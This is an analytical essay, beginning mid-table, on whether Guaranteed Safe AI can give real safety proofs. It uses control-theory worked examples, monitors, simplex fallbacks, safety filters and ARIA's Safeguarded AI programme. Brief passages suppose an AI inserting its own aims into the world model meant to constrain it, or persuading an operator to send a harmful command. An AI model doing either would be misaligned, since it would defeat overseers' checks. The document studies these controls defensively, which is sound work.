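| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Nothing |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | Its measured error on test data |
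| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked for whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed | Probabilities over the candidate models |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, fully audited by human experts | The experts' knowledge of the domain |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physics | A theorem, given the physics and the starting conditions |
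| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing needed |

Level 5 avoids the problem but severely limits what can be verified. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It can prove that a program sorts its list correctly, whatever the world is like, but it can't check a rule against harming people, because harm happens outside the program.

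Only level 4 includes soundness in its definition. It comes closest to the aim Tegmark (2023) sets for the field in *Provably Safe AI*, which is to make harm impossible under the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this level to require immense computation. They also note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to learn from data. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, are among the most ambitious proponents, claiming that physical, digital and even social systems can be "precisely modeled as formal systems". But their list of open challenges includes bounding the error when a computation stands in for a physical device, which is the control engineer's error bound, and turning that into practical bounds on the device's behaviour.

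The position paper puts hand-built models of known or controllable environments, such as those behind aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because the balancing robot's motor model came from textbook physics and tests, not from a formal proof. By the wording of the scale it belongs at level 3, yet engineers had good reason to trust it. So a level 3 model can come with a credible bound if the experts who audit it have knowledge and cheap tests like those motor engineers have. An expert-audited model of an economy would also be at level 3, but the audit would justify much less trust.

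A single system can combine rigorous models of its sensors with looser models of the people around it. If the specification depends on how those people behave, rigorous sensor models will not make up for a false assumption about them.

### Whether dangerous AI implies a world that can be modelled

Critics object that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to plan in. If AI can be that dangerous, they conclude, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

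The argument rebuts the extreme claim that nothing useful about the world can be predicted, but it doesn't show that a bound exists. A planner can choose a route it understands and needs to be right only about that route, while a safety proof has to cover every route the specification forbids.

Reliable success can also come from feedback instead of an accurate model. The controller u = −1.1x drives the deviation to zero for every a between 0.1 and 2.1, so we learn very little about a by watching it succeed. An AI system that corrects its plan as it goes could be both dependable and dangerous with only a rough model of its surroundings.

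Ammann's example of a good abstraction shows that a model can predict well without having a certified worst case. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Adding three springs to the simulated bat was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. Ammann notes that this abstraction has no certified error bound, and she would rely on a monitor during play to detect when it fails.

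In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann explains that the world model in this framework is best thought of as separate from the AI system. A capable system's internal model of the world might be excellent and still be useless to a verifier, because people could not read it or had no reason to trust it.

### Whether every strategy needs the same assumptions

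Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that the objection to world models applies to any strategy for safe AI, because every strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. Ammann adds that it isn't clear that GS AI needs more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones.

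Proponents are right that written assumptions are easier to challenge. In other safety-critical industries, a developer has to state the premises behind a safety claim, and a regulator can reject them. But leaving something out of a model can also be an assumption, and readers can miss it. A reader who has never thought about actuator delays will not notice that the worked example's equation assumes there are none.

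Strategies also differ in how strong their assumptions need to be. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Dalrymple and colleagues say one can conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles in the same operating domain, but they warn that even this could stop being true if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. That conclusion depends on future conditions resembling those of the test. A proof that the car never causes a collision is a far stronger claim, and it requires a model that covers everything other drivers might do. Every approach might be mistaken about the world, but that doesn't make the stronger claim easier to support.

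Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only path. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find.

In this theorem, a "model" is anything that satisfies the axioms. If no proof of safety exists, some world consistent with the axioms is unsafe, but the real world may not be that one. The theorem also doesn't help if the real world violates an axiom. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers compromised through the physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the software could still be valid, because the attacks used something the axioms left out.

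### What cheaper modelling would add

The remaining argument is that AI will do much of the work. A proof is easy to check even though finding one can be extremely hard, so people could use proofs from an AI system they do not trust. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for formal mathematics that is only 300 lines long. Progress on finding proofs has been quick. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems asked to write code together with a proof of its correctness succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language built for verification, and 27% of the time in Lean, a proof assistant.

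These results concern programs, and a critic Ammann quotes objects that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann expects AI to help there too. An AI assistant could draft parts of a world model, look for contradictions and derive surprising consequences from the model for human experts to judge. She would not fully automate the task, because an AI system could put its own mistakes or aims into the model meant to constrain it.

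Such help would be valuable, but models have no equivalent of the 300-line checker, which rejects a false proof whoever wrote it. A false model can pass every test that its developers think to run, as the model without a delay passed every test in which the controller was switched off. Even an AI system that could prove every provable theorem would still have to learn from observation whether the heater's limit is 4 degrees or 6.

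The prospects are better at level 4. Whether a coarse model is a sound abstraction of a trusted physical theory is a mathematical question, so it becomes easier to answer as proofs become easier to produce. An AI system could derive an error bound for a lock or a motor that no engineer would have had time to work out by hand. The bound would still depend on measurements showing that the device was built as described, but engineers already know how to take these measurements for locks and motors.

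## The case that the proof only moves the problem into its premise

Sceptics of GS AI mostly accept that a verifier could produce valid proofs. They argue that the hard part of safety is finding out whether the model matches the world, which a proof about the model doesn't establish. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says of combining a world model, a specification and a verifier that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The developer still has to convince everyone else that the model is accurate enough.

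Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use, but objects to papers that overstate what formal verification can do.

A rough calculation shows how much the premise matters. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most 1% if the world model is right, and the developers think there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. If they know nothing about what happens in that case, the best limit they can put on the overall risk is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Proving a limit of 0.1% instead of 1% would lower this only to about 5.1%. Halving the doubt about the model would lower it to about 3.5%, even with the original proof. The 5% is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure for the kind of world model GS AI needs.

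### Proofs about a simplified world

Dickson (2024) gives the most detailed version of the sceptical case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His main example is the self-driving car. Companies have invested heavily, lives are at risk, and engineers use formal methods on the cars' onboard models, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. He adds that a proof that a drone could never crash would be so valuable that some would already exist if they were remotely practical.

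This last argument proves less than it seems to. Robust control does provide proofs about aircraft, but they are conditional on an error bound, so nobody presents them as proofs that an aircraft cannot crash. The guarantee in GS AI's definition is also conditional, even if some of its proponents write as though they could get more.

Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. She also rejects Dickson's choice between a guaranteed failure rate of zero and a mere estimate, since a verifier can prove that a risk is at most 1%. Both replies are correct, but both assume a sound model. A proved limit of 1% depends on the world model as much as an estimate of 1% does.

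Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann answers that short periods may be enough, and describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller can take over from an advanced one. The verifier only has to check that the next couple of steps will leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. That makes the proof much easier, but working out which states are recoverable requires a model. With u = −1.1x as the backup, the model without a delay implies that the machine can recover from any deviation, but on the machine with the late actuator, switching to this backup would make the deviation grow.

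### Uncertain starting conditions

Even perfect physical laws can't be used to predict anything without data on the initial state of the world. Dickson thinks this data will be unobtainable for most serious AI threats. He said that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole body, and he notes that Google's researchers needed years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain.

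Ammann again answers that a conservative model doesn't need exact data, because its set can include every starting point consistent with the measurements. In the worked example, suppose the engineer knows only that the deviation starts between −10 and 10. The controller shrinks it by at least 60% a step, so after ten steps it is within about 0.001 of zero, wherever it started.

This works because the controlled machine shrinks differences between starting points. With the controller off and a = 1.2, the machine amplifies them, and an initial uncertainty of 0.01 grows to about 91 after 50 steps. Chaotic systems also amplify small differences, until the set of possible states includes nearly every state the system can reach. The set is still sound, but it can support only specifications that hold in almost all of those states. Ammann accepts this limit and says that GS AI suits scientifically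 well-understood domains where chaotic dynamics do not dominate.

So Dickson's objection fails for many systems with good feedback but holds for systems that amplify small differences. But no range of starting values can make up for a missing variable, such as a correction that a delayed actuator has received but not yet applied.

### Verified software and the Mars landing

Formal verification has worked best on software, but Dickson argues that this is little evidence that it will work on physical outcomes. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit or defective transistor would not stop the software. Dickson says about half of all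 Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

Ammann concedes that the systems whose verified properties people already rely on are simpler than the ones GS AI would need, and that building them takes a great deal of labour. Her hope that AI assistance will close this gap is a forecast, but she also argues that verified software would be valuable even if the method never went further, because it could remove many of the weaknesses that attackers use against power grids and water supplies. Engineers have already fully verified seL4, a small operating-system core.

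Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety, because learned systems will keep outperforming hand-written programs at some tasks and someone will have to deal with the risks of those systems. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a tool which only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as a user puts it in a loop and carries out its answers.

Proofs about software also depend on a premise about the physical world, that the chip carries out its instructions as described. People can usually rely on this premise because manufacturers design chips to match a logical description and test them against it, but nobody designed the Martian atmosphere to match a model. The lander example therefore shows that the premise has to cover more of the world when the specification does, and that evidence for the narrower premise doesn't carry over to the broader one.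 It does not show that proofs stop working outside software.

### Which parts of the model have to be right

A developer might try to assume less by modelling only what matters, but control engineers have found it hard to know what matters even for robots. In posts for a graduate course on feedback and learning, Ben Recht discusses how accurate a simulator has to be for a controller designed in it to work on a real machine. Recht is not writing about GS AI, but anyone building a world model faces a similar question.

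Recht's *Reticulating Splines* (2026) concludes that a model must be perfect "in exactly the right places", and that engineers usually can't know those places in advance. A paper presented in Recht's class found that a simple, inaccurate model of a car served an automated driver as well as a more accurate one. But two systems that behave almost identically on their own can behave completely differently once a controller is attached, as the machine in the worked example does with and without its delay. Another post, *Purposeful Predictions* (2026), asks how anyone could validate a claim that a simulator is highly accurate.

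One difficulty is that feedback can hide the machine's properties. Suppose the actuator in the worked example has an unknown strength b, so that x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t). Under u = −1.1x, each step multiplies the deviation by a − 1.1b. The table compares two machines.

| Machine | Multiplier under u = −1.1x | Multiplier under u = −0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2, b = 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| a = 2.3, b = 2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

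While the first controller runs, the two machines produce identical data, no matter how long the engineer records. If the engineer then switches to the gentler controller, the deviation shrinks to zero on one machine and grows by 30% per step on the other.

Small deliberate pushes on top of the usual correction would reveal b and so tell the machines apart, so Recht's claim that nobody can identify the parameters of a system under feedback is too strong in general. But someone has to be willing to make those pushes. Recht points out that operators of an expensive robot keep its basic controllers running at all times, for the robot's safety and their own. Operators of a power grid, one of the uses Ammann proposes for GS AI, have at least as much reason for caution.

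Roboticists often respond by training a controller on many simulated machines with randomly chosen parameters, hoping that the real machine resembles some of them. This also depends on a premise about which parameters to vary and how far. It would have helped with the delay only if someone had thought to vary it.

In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), Recht writes that real robustness comes from "engineering expertise rather than mathematical rigor", and from years of work in simulation and pilot programmes. He is mainly criticising optimal control there, and elsewhere he credits robust control for its warnings to engineers about the limits of simulators. On Theory of Computing Report, he doubts that most small robotics projects need sophisticated robust control, but he excepts complex aerospace systems. Other control theorists describe practice in similar terms. *The Milieu, Science & Logic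 of Feedback Control* reports that introductory courses teach students to build a linear model, design a controller on it, adjust it and walk away, and that this routine usually fails early on beyond simple examples.

Recht's posts support the sceptics' claim that most of the difficulty is in the modelling. They are less helpful on what to do instead, because pilot programmes find errors partly by letting them cause trouble on a small scale, and that doesn't work if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

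### Threat modelling instead of proof

Hatfield-Dodds would rather see the effort go into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem. One reason is that proofs about the AI system itself seem infeasible. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would be easier, but Hatfield-Dodds considers its conclusions irrelevant to the real program.

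GS AI can avoid this problem by checking each output instead of the network that produced it. The world model then has to do more, because an output is harmful only through its effects, which the model must predict. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro propose DNA synthesis machines that check that a sequence is provably safe before making it. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann's narrower test, whether a virus can enter human cells, would require far less progress, but it covers fewer of the ways DNA could do harm.

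Threat modelling also depends on its premise, because a list of threats is an informal model of the world and can omit a late actuator as easily as an equation can. But it directs attention to omissions. An engineer who asks "what if the correction arrives late?" has found a problem that no further checking of the original proof would have revealed. Once the delay is on the list, the verifier can reject the controller.

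Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann both favour a portfolio of approaches, so they disagree mainly about how to divide the effort. The calculation with the invented 5% supports Hatfield-Dodds as long as doubt about the model is much larger than the risk the proof allows. It supports more verification in domains where engineers already trust a bound and still need to work out what follows from it.

### Impossible, or beyond current methods

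Critics claim either that an error bound for a world model is impossible in principle or that nobody has a method for certifying one today.

In a comment that Ammann quotes, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich says that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a proof would require a perfect account of what one does not know. Ammann's reply is mostly about how to write a safety specification, so it doesn't fully answer this objection. But a conservative proof doesn't need a perfect account. The engineer in the worked example did not know the exact error in a, only that it was no larger than 0.3. Neither the comment nor the reply settles whether anyone could justify even a crude limit of that kind for an open environment.

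Dickson makes the claim about current methods and draws conclusions about the near term. He allows that a superintelligent AI might eventually make the modelling possible, though he thinks that would be too late to help. Hatfield-Dodds's remarks about microbiology are also about the state of the art. Recht, discussing a different subject, claims that engineers rarely know beforehand which parts of a model matter, but this doesn't rule out that they could learn it later.

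Ammann does not refute the claim about current methods. She argues from what AI assistance might soon make possible. This is consistent with her stated position, since she argues that GS AI deserves serious investment, not that it is certain to succeed. Someone who believed Dietterich would have little reason to fund research on world models for open environments, whereas someone who believed only Dickson might fund it without yet relying on the results. A single counterexample would overturn the claim about current methods. One would be a world model of a working power grid whose error bound independent engineers accepted on the same kind of evidence they would want for a motor.

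## The case for guarantees confined to engineered domains

Developers could restrict an AI system's environment until an error bound becomes credible, and seek guarantees only there. Control engineers already do some of this. The balancing robot's engineers, for example, kept its motor well within the range they had tested.

Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds both accept much of this middle position. Ammann limits GS AI to scientifically well-understood domains, and Hatfield-Dodds favours verified software. But a domain can also be well understood because people built it to be, as chip manufacturers do. If people can do the same for a warehouse or a network gateway, the error bound becomes a requirement they enforce rather than something they have to discover.

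### Operating domains

An operating domain is the set of conditions under which a system may run and its guarantee applies. For a self-driving car, these might be certain roads, speeds and weather. Suppose that in the worked example a depends on the load the machine carries, and is 1.2 at the usual load but 2.3 at the heaviest. The controller u = −1.1x fails at the heaviest load because the deviation grows when a exceeds 2.1. If a mechanical stop keeps the load light enough that a never exceeds 1.5, the original proof applies, and the engineer does not need to learn how the machine behaves under heavier loads.

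A guarantee that holds only within a domain also requires a way to detect when the system has left it. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle validated for particular road conditions and sensor performance. While driving, the vehicle has to keep checking that those conditions still hold, and work out what follows for safety when they don't. Zou points out that learned world models are mostly designed for prediction, so the operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds are often not part of the model.

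A mechanical stop physically prevents movement past a limit. Good visibility is harder to define and check, and nobody can make other drivers behave normally. The middle position is therefore most convincing where a physical or software barrier keeps the system inside its domain. If the domain is only described, the developer still needs evidence that operating conditions will stay within it.

### Contracts between components

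Engineers cannot describe a large system such as a power grid in one short equation, so they divide the work. In an assume-guarantee contract, the supplier of a component promises that it will behave a certain way if neighbouring components stay within stated limits.

Suppose two copies of the machine, each with the controller u = −1.1x, also push on each other. If one machine's deviation is at most 1 and the push from its neighbour is at most 0.6, its next deviation is at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Each machine's contract can therefore guarantee a deviation of at most 1, assuming pushes of at most 0.6. If each machine pushes the other by half its own deviation, the pushes never exceed 0.5 and both assumptions hold. The argument is not circular, even though each guarantee relies on the other, because both machines start within their limits and each guarantee about the next step depends only on the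 present step, so neither machine can be the first to exceed its limit.

Contracts can also expose hidden assumptions. If the actuator's supplier has to promise that a correction takes effect within the same step, an engineer can test that promise on a bench before anyone assembles the machine. But if nobody asks about timing, the contract will omit the delay, just as the equation did.

### Runtime monitors and the simplex architecture

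A runtime monitor compares what happens during operation with what the model allows. Suppose the machine starts from rest at x = 1, with no earlier correction pending. With u = −1.1x and a between 0.9 and 1.5, the model allows a next state between −0.2 and 0.4. If the actuator is late and a = 1.2, the next state is 1.2. This is outside the allowed range, so the monitor detects the fault immediately, even though it has no information about delays.

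A looser model makes the monitor slower to detect faults. With the repaired model from earlier, which allows disturbances of up to 0.8, the monitor would accept any next state from −1.0 to 1.2, so the late machine would narrowly pass. The alarm would come at the third step, when the state is −0.91, below the lowest allowed value of −0.87. A larger uncertainty set is more likely to contain the real machine, but it also lets more faulty behavior pass the monitor.

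In the simplex architecture, a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine most of the time, and a simple controller that engineers trust takes over when a check fails. The gentler controller from earlier, u = −0.5x, is a suitable fallback here. It keeps the loop stable for every a from 0.9 up to, but not including, 1.5, with or without a one-step delay.

The table shows the late machine with a = 1.2. The two columns agree at step 2 because the first controller's last correction was already on its way when the fallback took over.

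| Step | Deviation if u = −1.1x stays on | Deviation if u = −0.5x takes over at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | −0.91 | −0.19 |
| 4 | −1.47 | −0.40 |
| 7 | 1.68 | −0.12 |
| 10 | −1.80 | 0.06 |

The fallback is a poor choice for everyday use. On a machine with a = 1.2 and no delay, it removes 30% of the deviation per step, while the main controller removes 90%. The simplex architecture lets the engineer keep the faster controller and still have a safe response to a fault.

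However, the rescue relied on two more assumptions made in advance, that somebody foresaw delays when choosing the fallback and that the harm was reversible. With a = 1.2, the fallback gain of 0.5 would also have kept the system stable with a delay of two steps, but with a delay of three steps the deviation grows by about 6% a step. The monitor gave its alarm only after the deviation had reached 1.2, which is too late if the machine breaks at 1.1.

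### Short horizons and safety filters

Engineers can rely less on harm being reversible if they check each action before the machine carries it out. The black-box simplex architecture that Ammann describes does this over a short horizon, where predictions are much easier to bound. With the controller off, a deviation of 1 will be between 0.9 and 1.5 after one step, but could be anywhere from 0.35 to 58 after ten.

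A short prediction is enough only if it ends in a state from which the fallback can recover. Suppose the actuator can push by at most 3 units. At a deviation of 6, the fallback applies exactly 3, which is just enough to keep the deviation at 6 if a = 1.5. Beyond 6, the engineer cannot be sure that any correction will stop the growth. The check is therefore whether the next state is certain to be between −6 and 6.

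For example, an AI controller at x = 5 might propose a correction of −1 to save energy. The next state could be as high as 1.5 × 5 − 1 = 6.5, so the proposal fails. A safety filter can change the correction to −1.5, the smallest change that keeps the worst case at 6, and leave the AI controller in charge instead of handing over to the fallback. If a is actually 1.2, the original proposal would have left the deviation at 5, so the change was unnecessary.

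This filter also depends on the model. If a = 1.5, the actuator is late, and no earlier correction is on its way, the next state is 7.5 whatever the filter does, and a push of 3 can no longer bring the machine back.

In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Bajcsy and Fisac propose extending such filters to AI systems that interact with people. Their filter would monitor the AI system while it operates and change its intended action only as much as needed to keep the interaction safe. They model the interaction as a game in which the actions of both the person and the AI system affect what happens next. They present the general filter as a technical challenge for the control and AI communities to work on together, and do not claim to have finished it.

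The filter for the scalar machine needed a range for the next state and a region from which recovery was certain. A filter for a chatbot would need the equivalents for a conversation, so its model would have to cover what a person might do after reading an answer. If the model allows every possible reaction, the filter would block nearly everything, because almost any answer could lead to harm, but someone has to justify any reactions the model leaves out. The section on open environments covers how well learned filters work on unfamiliar inputs.

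*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) proposes applying control theory more widely, across ten layers that run from computer hardware through training and outputs to government. A controller at each layer would guarantee that layer's performance and pass a few well-behaved quantities to the next layer up, much as in an assume-guarantee contract. Perrier writes that to support a guarantee about an AI system's outputs, the model has to account for both the randomness in those outputs and the remaining error in identifying the system's parameters.

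But Perrier's worked example omits that identification error. It treats a safety score as a known weighted sum of the system's parameters plus random noise, then applies a standard optimal design that estimates the parameters from the score. Doyle showed in 1978 that this family of designs has no guaranteed margins. The example may still be robust, but a proof that it is optimal for its own model does not establish that it is robust.

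Perrier answers the objection that AI systems are too complex for such methods by arguing that approximate models can still provide useful safety bounds. Engineers do routinely rely on approximate models, but they have some evidence of how large the error is. Perrier lists tractable but faithful models of AI agents as future research, so for now the proposal is more a description of what a guarantee would need than a method for getting one.

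### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme running since mid-2024. Dalrymple, the first author of the GS AI position paper, was the programme's first director, and Ammann has since taken over. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies an AI's proposals before they take effect.

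Several of its first applications were attempts at guarantees in engineered domains. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Each device would learn to make local decisions that work well with those of the others. The university says the industry has not yet adopted this kind of learning because it lacks safety guarantees. Much of this environment is engineered, since a charger has a rated power and the network's wiring is known, but the car owners are less predictable.

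*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple that ARIA published on 28 November, describes the agency's change of course. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected at the time. ARIA had planned to spend £18 million on machine-learning research to make AI systems capable of using the programme's tools. Because Dalrymple now expected many of those capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help, the agency stopped the selection process for that funding and decided to broaden the tools instead. They are meant to become an open-source kit for building formal models, stating specifications and checking proofs.

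In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to tooling and makes cybersecurity the first focus for applications. She says the programme also changed because a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and it now aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper around one AI system offers less protection if people can easily get a similar system without one.

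None of these reasons concerns error bounds, and the change is not evidence that ARIA found power grids too hard to model. ARIA dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but the projects from the first call continue to their scheduled end. Ammann's thesis still lists energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices as later targets, to be attempted as the tools mature. It also still includes runtime monitors, and systems with a main controller and a backup. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still describes the theory teams as aiming for languages in which people can soundly over-approximate a wide range of domains.

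ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme page lists no results from these projects, which are very recent. Under the May 2026 call, a team starting on 1 September, the earliest date, would face its first test by independent attackers in mid-October.

Some evidence that AI can reduce the work comes from outside the programme. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which draws on an Ars Technica report, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove several security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system found the flaws and the proofs failed, as they should. The project covered only parts of the protocol, built on the Signal Foundation's earlier verification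 work, and had people review the key stages.

### Why software is easier to bound

ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives the best argument for starting with software. It defines "pure cyber" attacks as those that work by sending bits through wires to code running on hardware. ARIA argues that the attack surface for these attacks is bounded and can, in principle, be characterised completely. Even an attacker far cleverer than the defenders has to send some string of bits, so a proof that covers every possible string needs no model of how the attacker thinks.

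The list of possible inputs to a program is complete by construction. Few physical domains offer such a complete list. For example, an engineer can never be certain of having listed every way an actuator might fail.

In a programme called HACMS, the US defence research agency DARPA also tested formally verified components in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. It had attackers try to break into the vehicles, and the components withstood the attacks. The main obstacle to verification has been the labour it takes. By ARIA's figures, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 340 lines. AI could reduce this labour by finding the proofs.

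ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which exclude deceiving staff, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers' software and measuring physical side effects such as a chip's power use. In its call, ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks cause 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave 60–70% of that cost. Attackers can also work below the level that the proof covers. A compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program, and chip makers often describe their processors' behaviour only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

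ARIA also acknowledges in the call that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks. It therefore wants each team to build and verify for six weeks before a separate red team attacks the result for one week. A successful attack would refute some part of the premise, though a failed one would not confirm it.

### Dangers outside the bounded domains

One objection is that the domains people can bound may not be the ones where advanced AI is most dangerous. A grid controller that can only adjust chargers is easy to bound partly because it can do little. A general-purpose AI system is useful, and potentially dangerous, because it can write software, give advice and deal with strangers in settings nobody listed beforehand. Confining it to a narrow domain would remove much of its value, so its developers have a strong incentive not to. ARIA's reasons for changing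 the programme strengthen this objection. If powerful AI is openly available and countries do not agree on gatekeepers, the most dangerous systems may run with no guarantee.

ARIA's answer is to apply the guarantees to the systems an AI might attack. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. A firewall that provably rejects unauthorised commands would do so whichever AI system sent them, even one whose developer ignored every safety rule. ARIA also wants provably secure barriers that limit how far an attack can spread. If similar barriers can contain AI agents, they would restrict the environment of general-purpose systems, which the middle position otherwise struggles to do.

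This answers part of the objection, because many dangerous plans would involve breaking into computers at some point. ARIA expects that closing off those routes would make a successful attack harder and let defenders concentrate their limited resources on the routes that remain. An AI system that persuades an operator to send a harmful command with valid credentials still wouldn't need to defeat the firewall, and better software would do little to stop one from helping someone design a pathogen.

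## Whether high dimension makes the guarantee empty

A world model that covered people, software and power grids together would need far more variables than a model of a motor. An uncertainty set wide enough to contain the truth about such a world might be too wide to show that any useful action is safe. The guarantee would then be vacuous, meaning true but useless.

A guarantee can be empty even with only one variable. In the worked example, a controller u = −k·x has to keep a − k strictly between −1 and 1, and no single k does that for every a in a range 2 or more wide. If an engineer assumes only that a is between 0 and 3, that range correctly includes the machine's value of 1.2, but the engineer cannot prove any controller of this form safe.

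Whether adding variables makes the guarantee empty depends on what the engineer knows about the noise in the data, whether errors grow or shrink over time, and which parts of the system can affect each other.

### How much data it takes to narrow the set

The simplest argument that high dimension makes the guarantee empty is that it would require too many tests. An engineer who knows only that similar conditions lead to similar results can learn from each test only about conditions close to the one tested. Covering the range of one variable might take ten tests. Covering every combination of ten values per variable takes 1,000 tests for three variables and 10²⁰ for twenty. At a million tests a second, 10²⁰ tests would take about three million years.

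This covering argument is valid, but it assumes the engineer knows almost nothing. If the engineer knows the result is a weighted sum of the twenty variables, twenty well-chosen exact measurements determine all the weights. Real measurements are noisy, though, and the assumption about noise matters a great deal even for linear systems.

*The sample complexity of worst-case identification of FIR linear systems* (Dahleh, Theodosopoulos and Tsitsiklis, 1993) covers linear systems with a finite impulse response. The response of such a system to a single push ends after N steps, so N numbers describe the system completely. The engineer can apply any inputs of size up to 1. Each reading is wrong by at most δ, and the errors can take whatever values within that limit are worst for the engineer.

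They proved that it takes at least 2ᴺ⁻¹ + N − 1 steps to reach the best possible accuracy, which is an uncertainty set of diameter 2δ. They write that values of N around 20 or 30 often arise in practice. With one reading a second, the experiment would last at least six days for N = 20 and 17 years for N = 30.

The required length of the experiment grows exponentially with N because the number of ways to arrange N plus and minus signs does. Suppose that a certain pattern of N signs and its opposite never occur in the inputs, and that a plant's N response values follow that pattern, each of size δ/(N−1). The N contributions to the output never all have the same sign, so the output never exceeds δ in size. Noise can therefore cancel it, leaving the engineer with a record of only zeros. A plant with every sign flipped could produce the same record. The engineer cannot distinguish these two plants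 from the data, even though they differ by more than 2δ, so the experiment has to include every pattern or its opposite.

Accepting lower accuracy helps more than the paper's discussion suggests. Dahleh and colleagues call their result for looser targets "equally disappointing" because the required length still grows exponentially, but it grows much more slowly. For a diameter of 4δ instead of 2δ, their lower bound works out at only 24 steps for N = 30, but about 240,000 for N = 100 and more than 100 billion for N = 200. Working independently, Poolla and Tikku concluded in *On the Time-Complexity of Worst-Case System-Identification* (1994) that planning for worst-case noise requires unrealistic amounts of data.

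Independent random noise does much less damage because it averages out. The average of 10,000 readings is about 100 times as accurate as one reading. Worst-case noise can push every reading the same way, and then the average is no better than a single reading. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Robust Control from Coarse-Grained Identification* analyzes the same finite-response systems with random noise, where the number of samples needed grows only polynomially.

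Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved a similar result for linear systems with n states and p inputs. They assume that the engineer can measure every state, restart the system for each experiment and apply random inputs, and that the noise is independent and Gaussian. After R experiments, the bound on the model's error is proportional to

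√((n + 2p) / R)

All else equal, a system with twice as many states and inputs needs only about twice as many experiments. For 20 states, 5 inputs and 95% confidence, the theorem applies with 271 or more experiments, although high accuracy takes many more.

Linearity explains the contrast with the covering argument, while the contrast with the 1993 theorem comes largely from the noise assumption. The noise may not need to be fully random. Tikku and Ljung (1995) found in *Worst-case identification in l1 for f.i.r linear systems* that the amount of data needed can be "quite reasonable" if the noise's energy satisfies mild constraints.

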